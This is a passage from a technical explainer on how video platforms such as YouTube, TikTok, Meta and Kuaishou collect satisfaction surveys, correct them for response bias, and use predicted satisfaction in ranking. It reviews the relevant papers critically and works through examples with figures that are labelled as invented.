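YouTube has tried to reserve the top survey answer for exceptional videos by offering more favorable options. One of its surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so a viewer who found a video merely pleasant could choose "good". But dull and hateful videos both get the same answer, "not good". The results also can't be compared with those from a balanced scale, because a viewer with no strong feelings will probably choose "good" when there is no neutral option.

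The platform's goal determines which end of the scale needs more detail. TikTok built its survey model mainly to limit bad experiences. Its second survey asks whether a video is suitable for the platform, and users who object can say whether it was sexually suggestive, violent, hateful, spam or something else. YouTube asks for reasons at both ends of its star scale, after one or two stars and after four or five, but not after three.

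### The lukewarm answer

Before training a model, companies often reduce a survey question's several possible answers to two. They differ widely in how they treat the middle answers.

| Survey | Middle answer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, likelihood of return | Neither likely nor unlikely | Left out of training |
| TikTok, liking the video | Neither like nor dislike | Grouped with "like" in training |
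| Kuaishou, live streamers | Recommend occasionally | Grouped with "whenever the streamer goes live" |
| YouTube, star rating | Three stars | Not counted as valued watchtime |

Bakhshi and colleagues left out neutral answers because including them lowered the model's AUC by 2.3%. Clear cases are easier to tell apart, so leaving out the neutral ones should improve AUC somewhat. But in use, the model also has to score videos that would leave people indifferent, and its training data contains no examples of them.

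TikTok counts a neutral survey answer in opposite ways. Its satisfaction model is trained to detect "I don't like it", so "neither" is grouped with "like". Its overall measure of satisfaction counts only "like" in a video's favor, so "neither" lowers the score. If many users moved from disliking videos to not caring about them, the model would detect fewer bad experiences, but the overall measure wouldn't change.

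The question about live streamers comes from Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiLive-M3*, a public dataset with 25,403 answers from Kuaishou users. Users say how often the platform should recommend a streamer, which is closer to an instruction than to a judgment of quality. Those who choose "occasionally" then see an open question about what the streamer could improve. Guo and colleagues still count "occasionally" as positive feedback, the same as a request to see every broadcast.

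Li and colleagues included Kuaishou's "uncertain" option for ordinary videos so that people who aren't confident in their judgment don't have to guess. But a viewer who is quite sure that a video was mediocre must rate it too high, rate it too low, or say they're uncertain when they aren't.

### One measurement among several

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on any single question. Its model for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, treats survey answers, watch time, likes and dislikes as noisy measurements of three quantities that can't be observed directly: how much the user consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The model estimates all three for each viewing. Watch time measures only consumption, while likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys measure the other two together. Training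 skips missing survey answers instead of counting them as bad ones.

The ranking score uses consumption (how much people watch) and direction (how positive or negative their response is). It leaves out how actively people respond, because an active response can be hostile. In three separate training runs, viewings with likes and viewings with explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on direction but about the same on consumption.

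The gap in direction is partly built in, because the model learned that quantity from likes and dislikes. There is also no true value to compare the estimates with. Chang and colleagues can test whether the model predicts likes or watch time, but the meaning of the hidden quantities depends on which signals the engineers connect to each one and on the survey's questions.

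## Correcting for who is asked and who answers

Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a person who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most one questionnaire every seven weeks. At Google, users answer about 2% of the surveys they see. Christakopoulou and colleagues report in their reward-shaping study that roughly one in thousands of engagement signals comes with a satisfaction answer.

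Some datasets make questionnaire responses look more common than they are. In *SAQRec*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) report responses for about 1% of interactions, a hundred times Kuaishou's overall rate, but their data cover only 9,756 users who had responded to questionnaires and leave out people who never do. They trained their satisfaction model only on users who had given both positive and negative answers, which also excludes anyone who was satisfied every time.

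Having few survey answers makes estimates noisy, and a large platform can reduce the noise by collecting answers for longer. Kuaishou would get up to 100,000 answers from a billion views. But if the views that produce answers differ from those that don't, the estimates will be biased, and collecting more answers won't remove the bias.

### How a viewing enters the sample

A viewing produces a survey answer only if the ranker showed the video, the platform displayed a survey about it and the user replied. Each step excludes some viewings.

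A satisfaction model learns from videos that the old ranking showed to users, but it also has to score videos that were never shown. Surveying a random sample of views doesn't solve this, because the sample includes only videos that somebody saw. Yu and colleagues at TikTok mention this problem, which they call exposure bias, but the correction they describe accounts only for who answers the survey.

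Platforms also differ in when they ask. Kuaishou waits before showing its question, so people who swipe away immediately never see it. Google asks about an item sampled from the user's recent engagement history. Meta's surveys about returning to the platform appeared at random positions in the feed, even after skipped videos, according to Bakhshi and colleagues. Random placement captures recommendations that failed immediately, but some of the answers are about videos people barely saw.

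Bakhshi and colleagues sampled active and less active users separately, so the mix of users in their raw sample may not match the mix on the platform. For its interest survey on Reels, Meta picks viewing sessions at random each day and weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse. It still lists "reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery" among the improvements it has to make.

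### Weighting answers by their propensity

The usual correction for who replies is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the viewing would yield an answer. An answer that had a 4% chance of being given counts 25 times, because it stands for 25 similar viewings.

SAQRec uses this method to train its satisfaction model. Let e be the model's error on one viewing, p the propensity of that viewing and N the number of viewings. The platform would like to minimise the average error over all of them:

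Ideal loss = (1/N) × the sum of e over all viewings

It knows the error only where it has an answer, and a plain average over the answers gives too much influence to viewings that readily produce one. It therefore divides each known error by its propensity:

Weighted loss = (1/N) × the sum of e/p over answered viewings

A viewing enters this sum with probability p and then contributes e/p. Its expected contribution is p × e/p = e, the same as its contribution to the ideal loss. The two losses are therefore equal on average if every p is correct and greater than zero. For Kuaishou's early skips, p is zero, so no weighting of the answers Kuaishou does have can correct for their absence.

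Zhang and colleagues state the result as a theorem, but their printed loss divides by the number of answers instead of N. Their proof switches from one divisor to the other between its first and second lines. With one answer per 100 viewings, the printed loss is about 100 times the ideal loss. This doesn't harm training, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which model minimises it. But the same error in an estimate of the share of satisfied viewings could push the estimate above 100%. TikTok's weighted survey rates avoid the problem because Yu and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights.

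Zhang and colleagues define SAQRec's propensity in two ways, first as the probability that the platform showed a user a questionnaire, and later as the probability that the user's feedback is available. A model that predicts only whether the questionnaire was shown can correct for which users the platform asked, but not for which of them replied.

At a propensity of 0.05%, one answer counts 2,000 times, so a single careless tap can noticeably shift the model. SAQRec therefore clips propensities, which means raising any that fall below a set floor to that floor. A floor of 2% caps the weights at 50. Clipping reduces the variance between samples but adds some bias, because it again gives too little weight to people who rarely answer. With a floor of 100%, every weight would be 1 and there would be no correction.

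Zhang and colleagues also trained SAQRec without the weights. The full system ranked the video a user clicked next above 99 randomly chosen others in 36.4% of tests, compared with 35.2% for the unweighted version. Since the test measures clicks, it doesn't show that the satisfaction predictions became more accurate.

### Balancing the respondents

Meta used a variant called covariate balancing propensity scores for the three survey questions it compared. An ordinary propensity model is fitted to predict who will answer. The balancing method chooses propensities so that the weighted respondents also resemble the people they represent in recorded characteristics (covariates). Meta's covariates included age group, region, time on the platform, and levels of engagement and consumption. If half the people who see a survey are under 25 but only 30% of the respondents are, the weights should bring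 that share back to about half.

The equation that Bakhshi and colleagues print for this method ends by requiring that, for each characteristic, the predicted responses add up to the actual ones. Any ordinary logistic regression meets this condition, and it doesn't guarantee balance after weighting, so their check of the weighted data is more informative. After weighting, the group averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic. For a characteristic that half of all users share, this allows a gap of about five percentage points. They also trimmed extreme propensities.

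The check shows that the weighted respondents have roughly the right mix of ages, regions and habits. They could still be more satisfied than other people who match them on all three.

### When satisfied viewers answer more often

Suppose a platform has 5,000 satisfying viewings and 5,000 unsatisfying ones. Viewers answer the survey after 4% of the satisfying viewings and 1% of the unsatisfying ones, which gives 200 satisfied answers and 50 dissatisfied ones. The table shows how different weights change these counts.

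| Method | Satisfying | Unsatisfying | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All viewings (the truth) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Unweighted answers | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| True response rates | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| True response rates, floor of 2% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 67% |
| Overall response rate | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Response rates by whether the viewer finished | 7,619 | 2,381 | 76% |

Weighting by the true response rates would restore the correct figure, but the platform can't calculate those rates because it doesn't know how the people who didn't answer felt. If the users and videos look alike in its records, it knows only that 250 of 10,000 viewings produced an answer, so it gives every answer a weight of 40 and the estimate stays at 80%.

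Weighting by behavior that correlates with satisfaction reduces the error a little. In the last row, viewers are assumed to finish 80% of satisfying videos and 40% of unsatisfying ones, and finishing is assumed not to affect whether they answer. The response rate is then 3% for finished viewings and 1.75% for the others. Weighting by these rates removes four of the 30 percentage points of error.

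Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if, among cases with the same recorded features, replying is unrelated to what the reply would be. Otherwise they are "missing not at random". Weights based on recorded features are reliable only if the answers are missing at random. Recommender researchers often use the terms more loosely. *StableDR* (2022) describes ratings as missing not at random because users prefer to rate items they like, yet it defines propensity by features alone. It also discusses doubly robust methods, which combine the weights with a predicted error for every viewing and work if either the weights or the predictions are accurate. When satisfied viewers reply more often than dissatisfied ones with the same features, both can be wrong.

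If satisfied viewers of every video are four times as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, every video looks better than it is, but the order stays the same. The gaps between videos do change. True rates of 50% and 90% appear as 80% and 97%, so satisfaction would make less difference between those two videos in a value formula that adds it to other predictions. The order can also change if the difference in reply rates between satisfied and dissatisfied viewers varies from video to video. Suppose 50% of the viewers of a cooking lesson are satisfied, and 60% of the viewers of a political argument. If satisfied viewers of the lesson are four times as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, while both groups are equally likely to reply about the argument, the survey would reverse the order, with 80% for the lesson and 60% for the argument.

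### Corrections at Google and TikTok

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google found that survey response rates rose with satisfaction ratings, from roughly 1% to 3.5%. An unanswered survey has no rating, so their chart of this relationship must use group averages or predicted ratings, but they don't explain which.

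They built a neural network with two branches that share the same representations of the user, the item and the context. One branch learns from answered surveys to predict the rating. The other learns from every survey Google displayed to predict whether the user will respond, and its predictions supply the weights for training the rating branch. Because so few people respond, the researchers trained the response branch on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then scaled its predictions down to match the true response rate. This worked better than training on data with the original 2% response rate.

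They clipped the weights heavily, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates as limits. All viewings in the least responsive quarter therefore get the same weight, although the method is meant to represent those viewings better.

In offline tests, weighting reduced rating errors where the predicted response rate was low and did no harm where it was high. In a live test, the researchers divided users into random groups and compared groups with different response rates. Unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall, with the largest fall where response rates were lowest and a slight rise where they were highest. Random groups differ partly by chance, so the overall fall is better evidence than the pattern across groups.

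These results support using the weighting to improve recommendations, but they don't show that the model's predictions are accurate for people who don't reply. The offline errors were measured only on people who replied, even in groups where few did. The response branch also uses only features of the user, item and context. If dissatisfied users reply less often than satisfied users with the same features, the branch will overestimate the dissatisfied users' chance of replying, and their answers will get too little weight.

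TikTok's correction has the same limitation. Yu and colleagues predict who will submit an answer, and one of their most useful features is how many surveys the user has submitted before. Weighting raised the satisfaction model's AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer. But even the users in that quarter had answered, and the paper doesn't report how many of them there were. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people answer at random. Weighting makes this worse when those people seldom reply, because their random answers get the most weight.

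The choice of weights also affects how successful a new ranking appears. In TikTok's A/B tests, the share of survey answers that flagged sexual content fell by 1.44% without weights and by 3.9% with them.

Response bias can remain even when two rankings are compared in an experiment. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but according to *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), the people who answer in each group may still differ, because the new ranking can affect who replies. Suppose a new ranking leaves actual satisfaction at 50% but raises the response rate after satisfying viewings from 4% to 5%, while the rate after unsatisfying viewings stays at 1%. Satisfaction as measured by the survey would then rise from 80% to 83%.

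### Estimating the missing answers

Companies keep transcripts of customer service conversations even when nobody rates them, which allows a rare estimate of how much customers who don't leave ratings can differ from those who do. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) uses transcripts to predict satisfaction in 8,880 sessions. The average prediction was 3.62 out of five for the 537 sessions that customers had rated and 2.91 for the 8,343 they hadn't. The company could check the predictions only against sessions with ratings, so the lower average is reliable only if the method also works for sessions without them.

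*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) begins by assuming nothing about the people who didn't reply. In the example above, all 9,750 unanswered viewings could have been unsatisfying, or all of them satisfying, so the true share of satisfying viewings could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%. Surveying ten times as many viewings wouldn't narrow this range, because its width depends on the proportion of answers that are missing.

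A shadow variable can narrow it. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) defines this as something related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, unrelated to whether the answer is missing. Finishing the video fits the definition in the worked example. Of the 200 satisfied answers, 160 came from finished viewings, or 80%. Of the 50 dissatisfied ones, 20 did, or 40%. If these percentages also hold for people who didn't reply, only one mix of viewings can produce the 6,000 finished ones in the platform's records:

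0.8 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = 6,000

The shadow variable method recovers the true 50% from the same data that gave 76% with ordinary weights. The weights assume that, among people who finished a video, those who replied were as satisfied as those who didn't reply. The shadow variable method assumes that, among satisfied people, those who replied were as likely to have finished the video as those who didn't reply.

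That assumption can fail too. Kuaishou's question appears while the video is playing, so people who keep watching probably have more time to answer it. People who finish the video would then be more likely to reply, for reasons unrelated to satisfaction.

Classical versions of the method need a shadow variable informative enough to produce a single estimate. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and accept a range instead. They tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that human annotators had rated from one to five. They used language models simulating customers to choose which ratings to hide, and other language models to derive shadow variables from the conversations, such as whether the customer's problem had been solved. The average range shrank by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. Yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest range, at 0.16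 points. Describing the customer's personality could make a shadow variable more informative about the rating, but also more likely to break the assumption, since personality affects who leaves ratings.

Since language models decided who replied, the experiment can't show whether the assumption holds for real customers. Its task was also much easier than a video platform's. The starting range of 2.05 points on a five-point scale implies that about half the simulated customers left a rating. With a 2% response rate, that range would be 3.92 points out of a possible four. The platform would also have only the video and the viewer's actions to analyze, rather than a conversation.

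## Adding predicted satisfaction to the ranking score

Once a platform has corrected its survey answers for bias, it still has to use them in the ranking. The least invasive method does not change the ranker. Engineers train a small satisfaction model on the ranker's existing predictions and add its output to the value formula as a term. If the term does harm, they can set its weight to zero to restore the old ranking.

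The satisfaction model can be small because its inputs are the ranker's predictions. The ranker has already trained on enormous numbers of clicks, likes and viewing times, and it produces a short list of predictions about a user and a video. A few thousand survey answers may be enough to learn which mix of those predictions goes with a satisfied answer, though they would hardly be enough to train a large network on raw viewing histories.

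### What the extra term can change

In the simplest version, the satisfaction model uses nothing but the ranker's predictions, the Ys of the value formula, and gives each a weight of its own:

s = a₁Y₁ + a₂Y₂ + … + aₖYₖ

Suppose the platform multiplies s by a strength c and adds it to the old score V:

V + cs = (w₁ + ca₁)Y₁ + (w₂ + ca₂)Y₂ + … + (wₖ + caₖ)Yₖ

The result is the old formula with different weights. The survey answers changed the weights but added no information about any particular video, so two videos with identical predictions still get identical scores, even if one satisfies people and the other doesn't. This is a limitation because Google's ratings varied widely among viewings with the same completion ratio.

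To tell such videos apart, the satisfaction model needs inputs that the value formula lacks, such as the video's topic. Both of Meta's published models use extra inputs. The satisfaction model can also combine predictions in ways that a sum can't, for instance by counting a high predicted chance of a comment in a video's favor only when the predicted chance of a like is also high.

### Meta's interest model for Reels

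Lv, Hogg and colleagues presented Meta's User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model at the RecSys conference in 2025. According to Meta's engineering post of January 2026, its inputs are the main ranking model's predictions and new features that describe the video and the user's behavior and interests. For training, Meta reduces the one-to-five survey answers to two values. This removes some noise, because the difference between a four and a five may only reflect how a person uses the scale, but it also loses any real difference between a good match and a perfect one.

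UTIS runs alongside the final ranking model, and its output enters the value formula. Meta also uses UTIS earlier, when the system chooses candidates. It helps re-rank each user's list of interests, and the system then looks for more videos that fit the top ones. Meta also trains some of the retrieval models to reproduce UTIS predictions. This training is more invasive than adding a prediction to the value formula because it changes the models that choose the candidates.

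In offline tests, Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had previously used to judge whether a video matched someone's interests.

| Measure | What it counts | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct judgments among all judgments | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Real matches among the videos marked as matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

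Accuracy rose by 12 points and precision by about 15. A reader of PPC Land's (2026) report could easily infer a gain of 23 points, because its closing summary puts the old rule's precision of 48.3% next to the new model's accuracy of 71.5%. The body of the report gives both measures correctly.

The three measures together also imply that about 39% of the survey answers counted as a match, a figure the post doesn't mention. In 1,000 rated videos, the old rule would mark about 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly. UTIS would mark about 411, 260 of them correctly. But the old rule is a weak baseline, because a rule that never marked any video as a match would be right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. A comparison with the score that Reels already used for ranking would be more informative, but the post doesn't include one.

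The live test is better evidence, because predictions that work on old data can fail once they influence what people see. Meta reports an A/B test with more than 10 million users in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. The improved ratings suggest that UTIS's predictions still worked in live use. However, the ratings are presumably answers to the same survey question UTIS was trained on, so they don't show that users were more satisfied in any other sense. In its post, Meta doesn't give margins of error or specify whether the tested version changed the final ranking, the choice of candidates or both.

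### Boosts and demotions

Bakhshi and colleagues published more of the calculations for Retentive Relevance, the question about how likely users are to return for similar posts. Their satisfaction model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the ranker's engagement predictions, recent engagement rates, facts about the video, the user's past interactions and signs of negative feedback. "Likely" and "very likely" count as positive answers, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative ones.

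Let p be the predicted probability of a positive answer. The new score is:

New score = old score + boost − demotion

Boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

Demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

The researchers chose the two thresholds for their precision. Above 0.76, about 80% of the answers were positive, and below 0.38, about 60% were negative. Roughly 40% of the demoted videos would therefore have received a positive answer. The formula limits the harm from these errors because the demotion is almost zero just below 0.38 and grows as p falls. If these percentages leave out neutral answers, as the training data did, the share of boosted videos that make people want to return is below 80%.

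The values of α and β are not public, so the example below uses invented ones, 0.10 for α and 0.5 for β. The values of p are also invented. The old scores are those of the three videos used to explain the value formula.

| Video | Old score | p | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.76 | 0.20 | −0.5 × 0.18 = −0.09 | 0.67 |
| Prank | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.62 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.72 |

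The ranking reverses, with the lesson moving from last to first and the argument from first to last. The prank keeps its score because its predicted satisfaction lies between the thresholds.

The boost is a step, so a small prediction error near 0.76 can change a lesson's rank. If the model had given the lesson 0.75 instead of 0.80, it would have received no boost and stayed last at 0.62. A lesson with a prediction of 0.99 would gain no more than one with 0.77. A boost that started at zero and grew, as the demotion does, would avoid the jump.

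Bakhshi and colleagues tested the formula on live traffic for 14 days.

| Outcome | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825% | ±0.075 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | ±0.039 |
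| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |

The paper labels its results column as percent changes but refers to percentage points in the caption. Percent is more plausible because sessions per user is not itself a percentage. If so, users opened the app about three more times per 10,000 sessions, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6. The researchers list only the statistically significant changes, so it is unknown how many other outcomes they checked.

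The falls in complaints are much larger and more certain than the rise in sessions. One would expect such falls from a model whose inputs include signs of negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues report results only for the boost and the demotion together, so it is unclear which of them caused these changes. A demotion based on negative feedback alone, without any survey, might have reduced complaints just as much.

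### Facebook's dislike model and YouTube's 2019 ranker

Facebook had already tried a ranking term based on negative feedback. According to internal documents from 2022 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook still built a model to predict the probability that a user would dislike a post, and included feedback such as taps on the X in the post's corner. When the ranking used this model, answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and answers about whether posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

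This design is attractive because the surveys measured the result but didn't supply the training target, so the improvement can't come from a model that has only learned the quirks of one survey question. The result also suggests that a platform can raise survey scores considerably with feedback it already collects.

Facebook has also used predicted survey answers directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Meta's public description of the Facebook feed lists the same prediction among more than 100 models, and groups the most used ones into three levels by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. "Worth your time" is in the middle level, below predicted clicks, shares and viewing time.

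YouTube built satisfaction into its ranker. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a single network that predicts several competing objectives. Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, groups these into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes and dismissals. The satisfaction objectives also included survey answers, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

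The network uses a design called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts. All objectives share several smaller networks, called experts, and each objective has a gate that determines how much it uses each expert. What the experts learn from plentiful clicks can then improve predictions of survey answers, which are scarce. UTIS gets a similar benefit by taking the ranker's finished predictions as inputs. The difference is that training UTIS on survey answers can't make the click predictions worse, and Meta can add or replace a survey question without retraining the ranker. However, UTIS can't use information the ranker discarded in making its predictions unless engineers supply it as a separate feature.

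### Choosing the weights

A platform that adds predicted satisfaction to the ranking score still has to decide how much weight to give it. Many platforms would like to use the weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues explain that both ways of estimating these weights have serious problems.

One way to choose the weights is to run experiments. Testing every combination of just three values for each of ten weights would take 59,049 experiments, and a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. Each experiment also has to be very large. Suppose a stronger boost would have raised Meta's gain in sessions from 0.030% to 0.035%. The margin of error in the 14-day test was ±0.026 percentage points, about five times that difference. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, Meta would need about 27 times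 as many users to bring it down to 0.005 points.

The alternative is to analyse the behavior of existing users, which gives much more precise estimates, but these may reflect correlation rather than cause. For example, people on holiday may comment more and open the app more often. Without accounting for the holiday, analysts would attribute the extra visits to the comments, and the platform would give comments too much weight.

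Good weights can also go out of date when engineers change something else. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report this problem at YouTube, where a small neural network had replaced a hand-designed formula for combining the predictions. With fixed weights on the objectives, one change to the network's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15%. After YouTube began adjusting the weights automatically, the same change shifted it by only 1.46%.

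The adjustment relies on videos that YouTube promotes to the top at random. The system measures how well the combined score correlates with each secondary objective on these videos, and it looks for weights that keep every correlation above a set floor while affecting the main objective as little as possible. Engineers still decide the trade-off by tuning the floors in live experiments, and the procedure then keeps it stable.

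### Value, noise and manipulation

Facebook's emoji reactions show what can go wrong when a company simply picks a weight. When Facebook introduced them, it gave every emoji, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) recounts this case and offers a theory of what the weights should depend on.

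In their model, two producers compete for one user, and one of them has the better item. The platform scores each item with a weighted sum of its predictions of several user behaviors. Each behavior has three properties. Its value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Its variance is the amount of noise in the platform's predictions. Its strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to provoke it artificially, for example with a misleading thumbnail.

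If the errors in the predictions are independent, the weights that give the better item the greatest chance of ranking first are proportional to:

Weight = value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose predicted survey answers have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 1, while predicted completion has a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.25. The formula gives them weights of 0.6 and 1.2. The survey prediction is twice as faithful but has four times the variance, so it gets half the weight. With these weights, the better item ranks first 73% of the time, compared with 70% for weights based on faithfulness alone and 66% for either prediction on its own.

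So even a noisy survey prediction is worth adding, and giving it too much weight loses some of the benefit. But UTIS and the Retentive Relevance model calculate their predictions largely from the ranker's engagement predictions. If the ranker overestimates the chance that someone will finish a video, the satisfaction model will probably overestimate their satisfaction too. Because the errors are then not independent, the simple formula no longer gives the best weights, and the survey term usually adds less than in this example.

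In the theory, the two producers find it equally hard to provoke clicks or likes, so they put equal effort into it and their efforts cancel out. The ranking stays the same, and the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy a behavior is to manipulate. The producers' effort is still wasted, so they are better off when the platform gives more weight to behaviors that are hard to provoke. Milli and colleagues note that the result for users would change if the effort also made the content better. That result presumably also depends on manipulation being equally hard for both producers, since an honest rival would not match a producer who is unusually good at clickbait.

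Private survey answers look harder to manipulate than clicks, but predicted answers may not be. If a satisfaction model treats a high chance of a click as a sign of satisfaction, a thumbnail that raises predicted clicks will raise predicted satisfaction too.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. They estimated weights for six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger) from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. Since the data contained no survey answers, they assumed that a "love" was worth 1 and that every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". The formula's weights produced more total value than Facebook's own weights. They also beat weights based only on value-faithfulness, which would have been the best possible if the predictions had no noise.

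That comparison supports taking noise into account, but the measure of value is rough, because people may love a false story that flatters them as much as a true one. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality websites, which is more persuasive because the formula wasn't designed to produce either result. The test gave every user the same ranking, so it doesn't show how the weights would perform in a personalised feed.

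### What a weak prediction can achieve

At the 2024 workshop, one platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which shows how noisy the extra term can be. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that the viewing with the higher prediction gets the better answer in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The tenth of viewings with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall average. A gain of that size can be valuable across millions of viewings, but it is a poor reason to overrule a large difference in the old score, which is a good reason to keep boosts modest.

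The predictions may be better than this suggests, because survey answers are noisy. If half the variation in the answers came from careless taps and differences in how people use the scale, the predictions' correlation with underlying satisfaction would be about 0.28, and the model would order about 59% of pairs correctly.

The predictions may also be less useful than the correlation suggests. The correlation is typically calculated across many users, whereas a ranking compares videos for one user. A model can achieve a positive correlation just by learning that some people rate everything highly. For such a person, the model adds the same amount to every video's score, so the order doesn't change. Under Meta's formula, if all of a user's predictions are above 0.76, every video gets the same boost.

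Results from YouTube Shorts show how much of a prediction can come from such background facts. One part of Chang and colleagues' model uses only the length of the video, the context of the session and the user's general habits. Another part is meant to estimate the value of this particular video to this user. The researchers measured how well each part picked out viewings that led to a like, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The background part alone scored 0.186, the other part alone scored 0.072, and the two together scored 0.319.

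Chang and colleagues keep the two apart with a stop-gradient, which lets the main training use the background part's output without changing that part's parameters. The other part then has to account for whatever the background facts don't, and only its estimates go into the ranking score. This is a much larger change than adding a term, because the new model replaced the one that had supplied predictions at an early scoring stage. In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

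A survey model can also be more accurate on some subjects than on others. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms told the workshop they had seen such differences, for example between cats and politics. A single weight for the satisfaction term is then too high for one subject or too low for the other. The remedy they mention is to collect more survey answers where the model is weak.

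In *DrEM*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address noise in each pair of videos separately. Kuaishou uses a trained model rather than a fixed formula to combine its predictions, and this model learns partly from pairs of videos ordered by those same predictions. If noise has reversed a pair, the model learns the wrong order. The chance of a reversal depends on the gap between the two predictions and on how noisy each is. On the log-odds scale the researchers use, if two predictions differ by 0.5 and each has a standard error of 0.5, their order would be wrong about 24% of the time.

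Their training method corrects for the estimated chance that a pair's observed order is reversed. It gives the observed order more than its usual weight and gives the opposite order a negative weight. These weights are 1.46 and −0.46 for a 24% chance of reversal, and 5.5 and −4.5 for a 45% chance. The correction is right on average if the estimated chances are right, but the least reliable pairs have the largest effect on any one round of training.

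Huang and colleagues estimate the noise for each video by comparing predictions with what users then did. This is practical for likes and comments, which Kuaishou can observe for every viewing. At Kuaishou's survey response rate, however, a video would need more than 100,000 views to collect ten answers. At that rate, a platform could estimate the noise in its satisfaction predictions only for very popular videos or for large groups of similar ones.

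## Training a ranker on imputed satisfaction labels

A platform can train the ranker itself to predict satisfaction instead of adding a term to the value formula. Few viewings have survey answers, so the platform uses a satisfaction model's predictions, called pseudo-labels, as training targets for the rest.

SAQRec, a joint project of Renmin University and Kuaishou, uses pseudo-labels in this way. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the CIKM conference in October 2024. It became a starting point for later systems such as EASQ, which Li and colleagues tested against it.

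### The satisfaction model

SAQRec's main dataset covers one week of 2023 on a short-video platform, with 9,756 users, 381,150 videos and about 6.5 million interactions. The users gave 62,026 questionnaire answers, 44,172 positive and 17,854 negative. That is about six answers per user, but at least five in six videos have no answer.

To score videos that nobody has rated, the satisfaction model uses embeddings from a recommendation model trained earlier. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or a video, and videos that attract the same people tend to have similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues freeze the embeddings, so training on survey answers changes only the layers that compute a satisfaction score from them. If training also changed the embeddings, it would change only those of users and videos with survey answers, and the model might then score the others incorrectly.

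Freezing the borrowed model also has a drawback. If that model learned from clicks, it may give nearly the same embedding to a video with a misleading thumbnail and a video on the same subject with an accurate one, because the same people clicked on both. The satisfaction model will then give them similar scores, even if the misleading one disappoints nearly everyone.

### Separating good clicks from bad ones

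In this data, a click means that the user watched a video for longer than a set threshold, and users said they were dissatisfied with many of the videos they clicked. The ranker therefore receives three lists for each user: up to 100 clicked videos, 25 the user called satisfying and five the user called dissatisfying. A transformer, a neural network that interprets each item in the context of the others, summarizes each list.

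An attention step then compares every clicked video with the summary of satisfying videos. If aᵢ is the similarity of clicked video i, its weight is:

Weight of video i = exp(aᵢ) / [exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ)]

The ranker uses a weighted average of the clicked videos as a profile of what satisfies this user, and builds a profile of what dissatisfies them in the same way. The similarities in the example below are invented.

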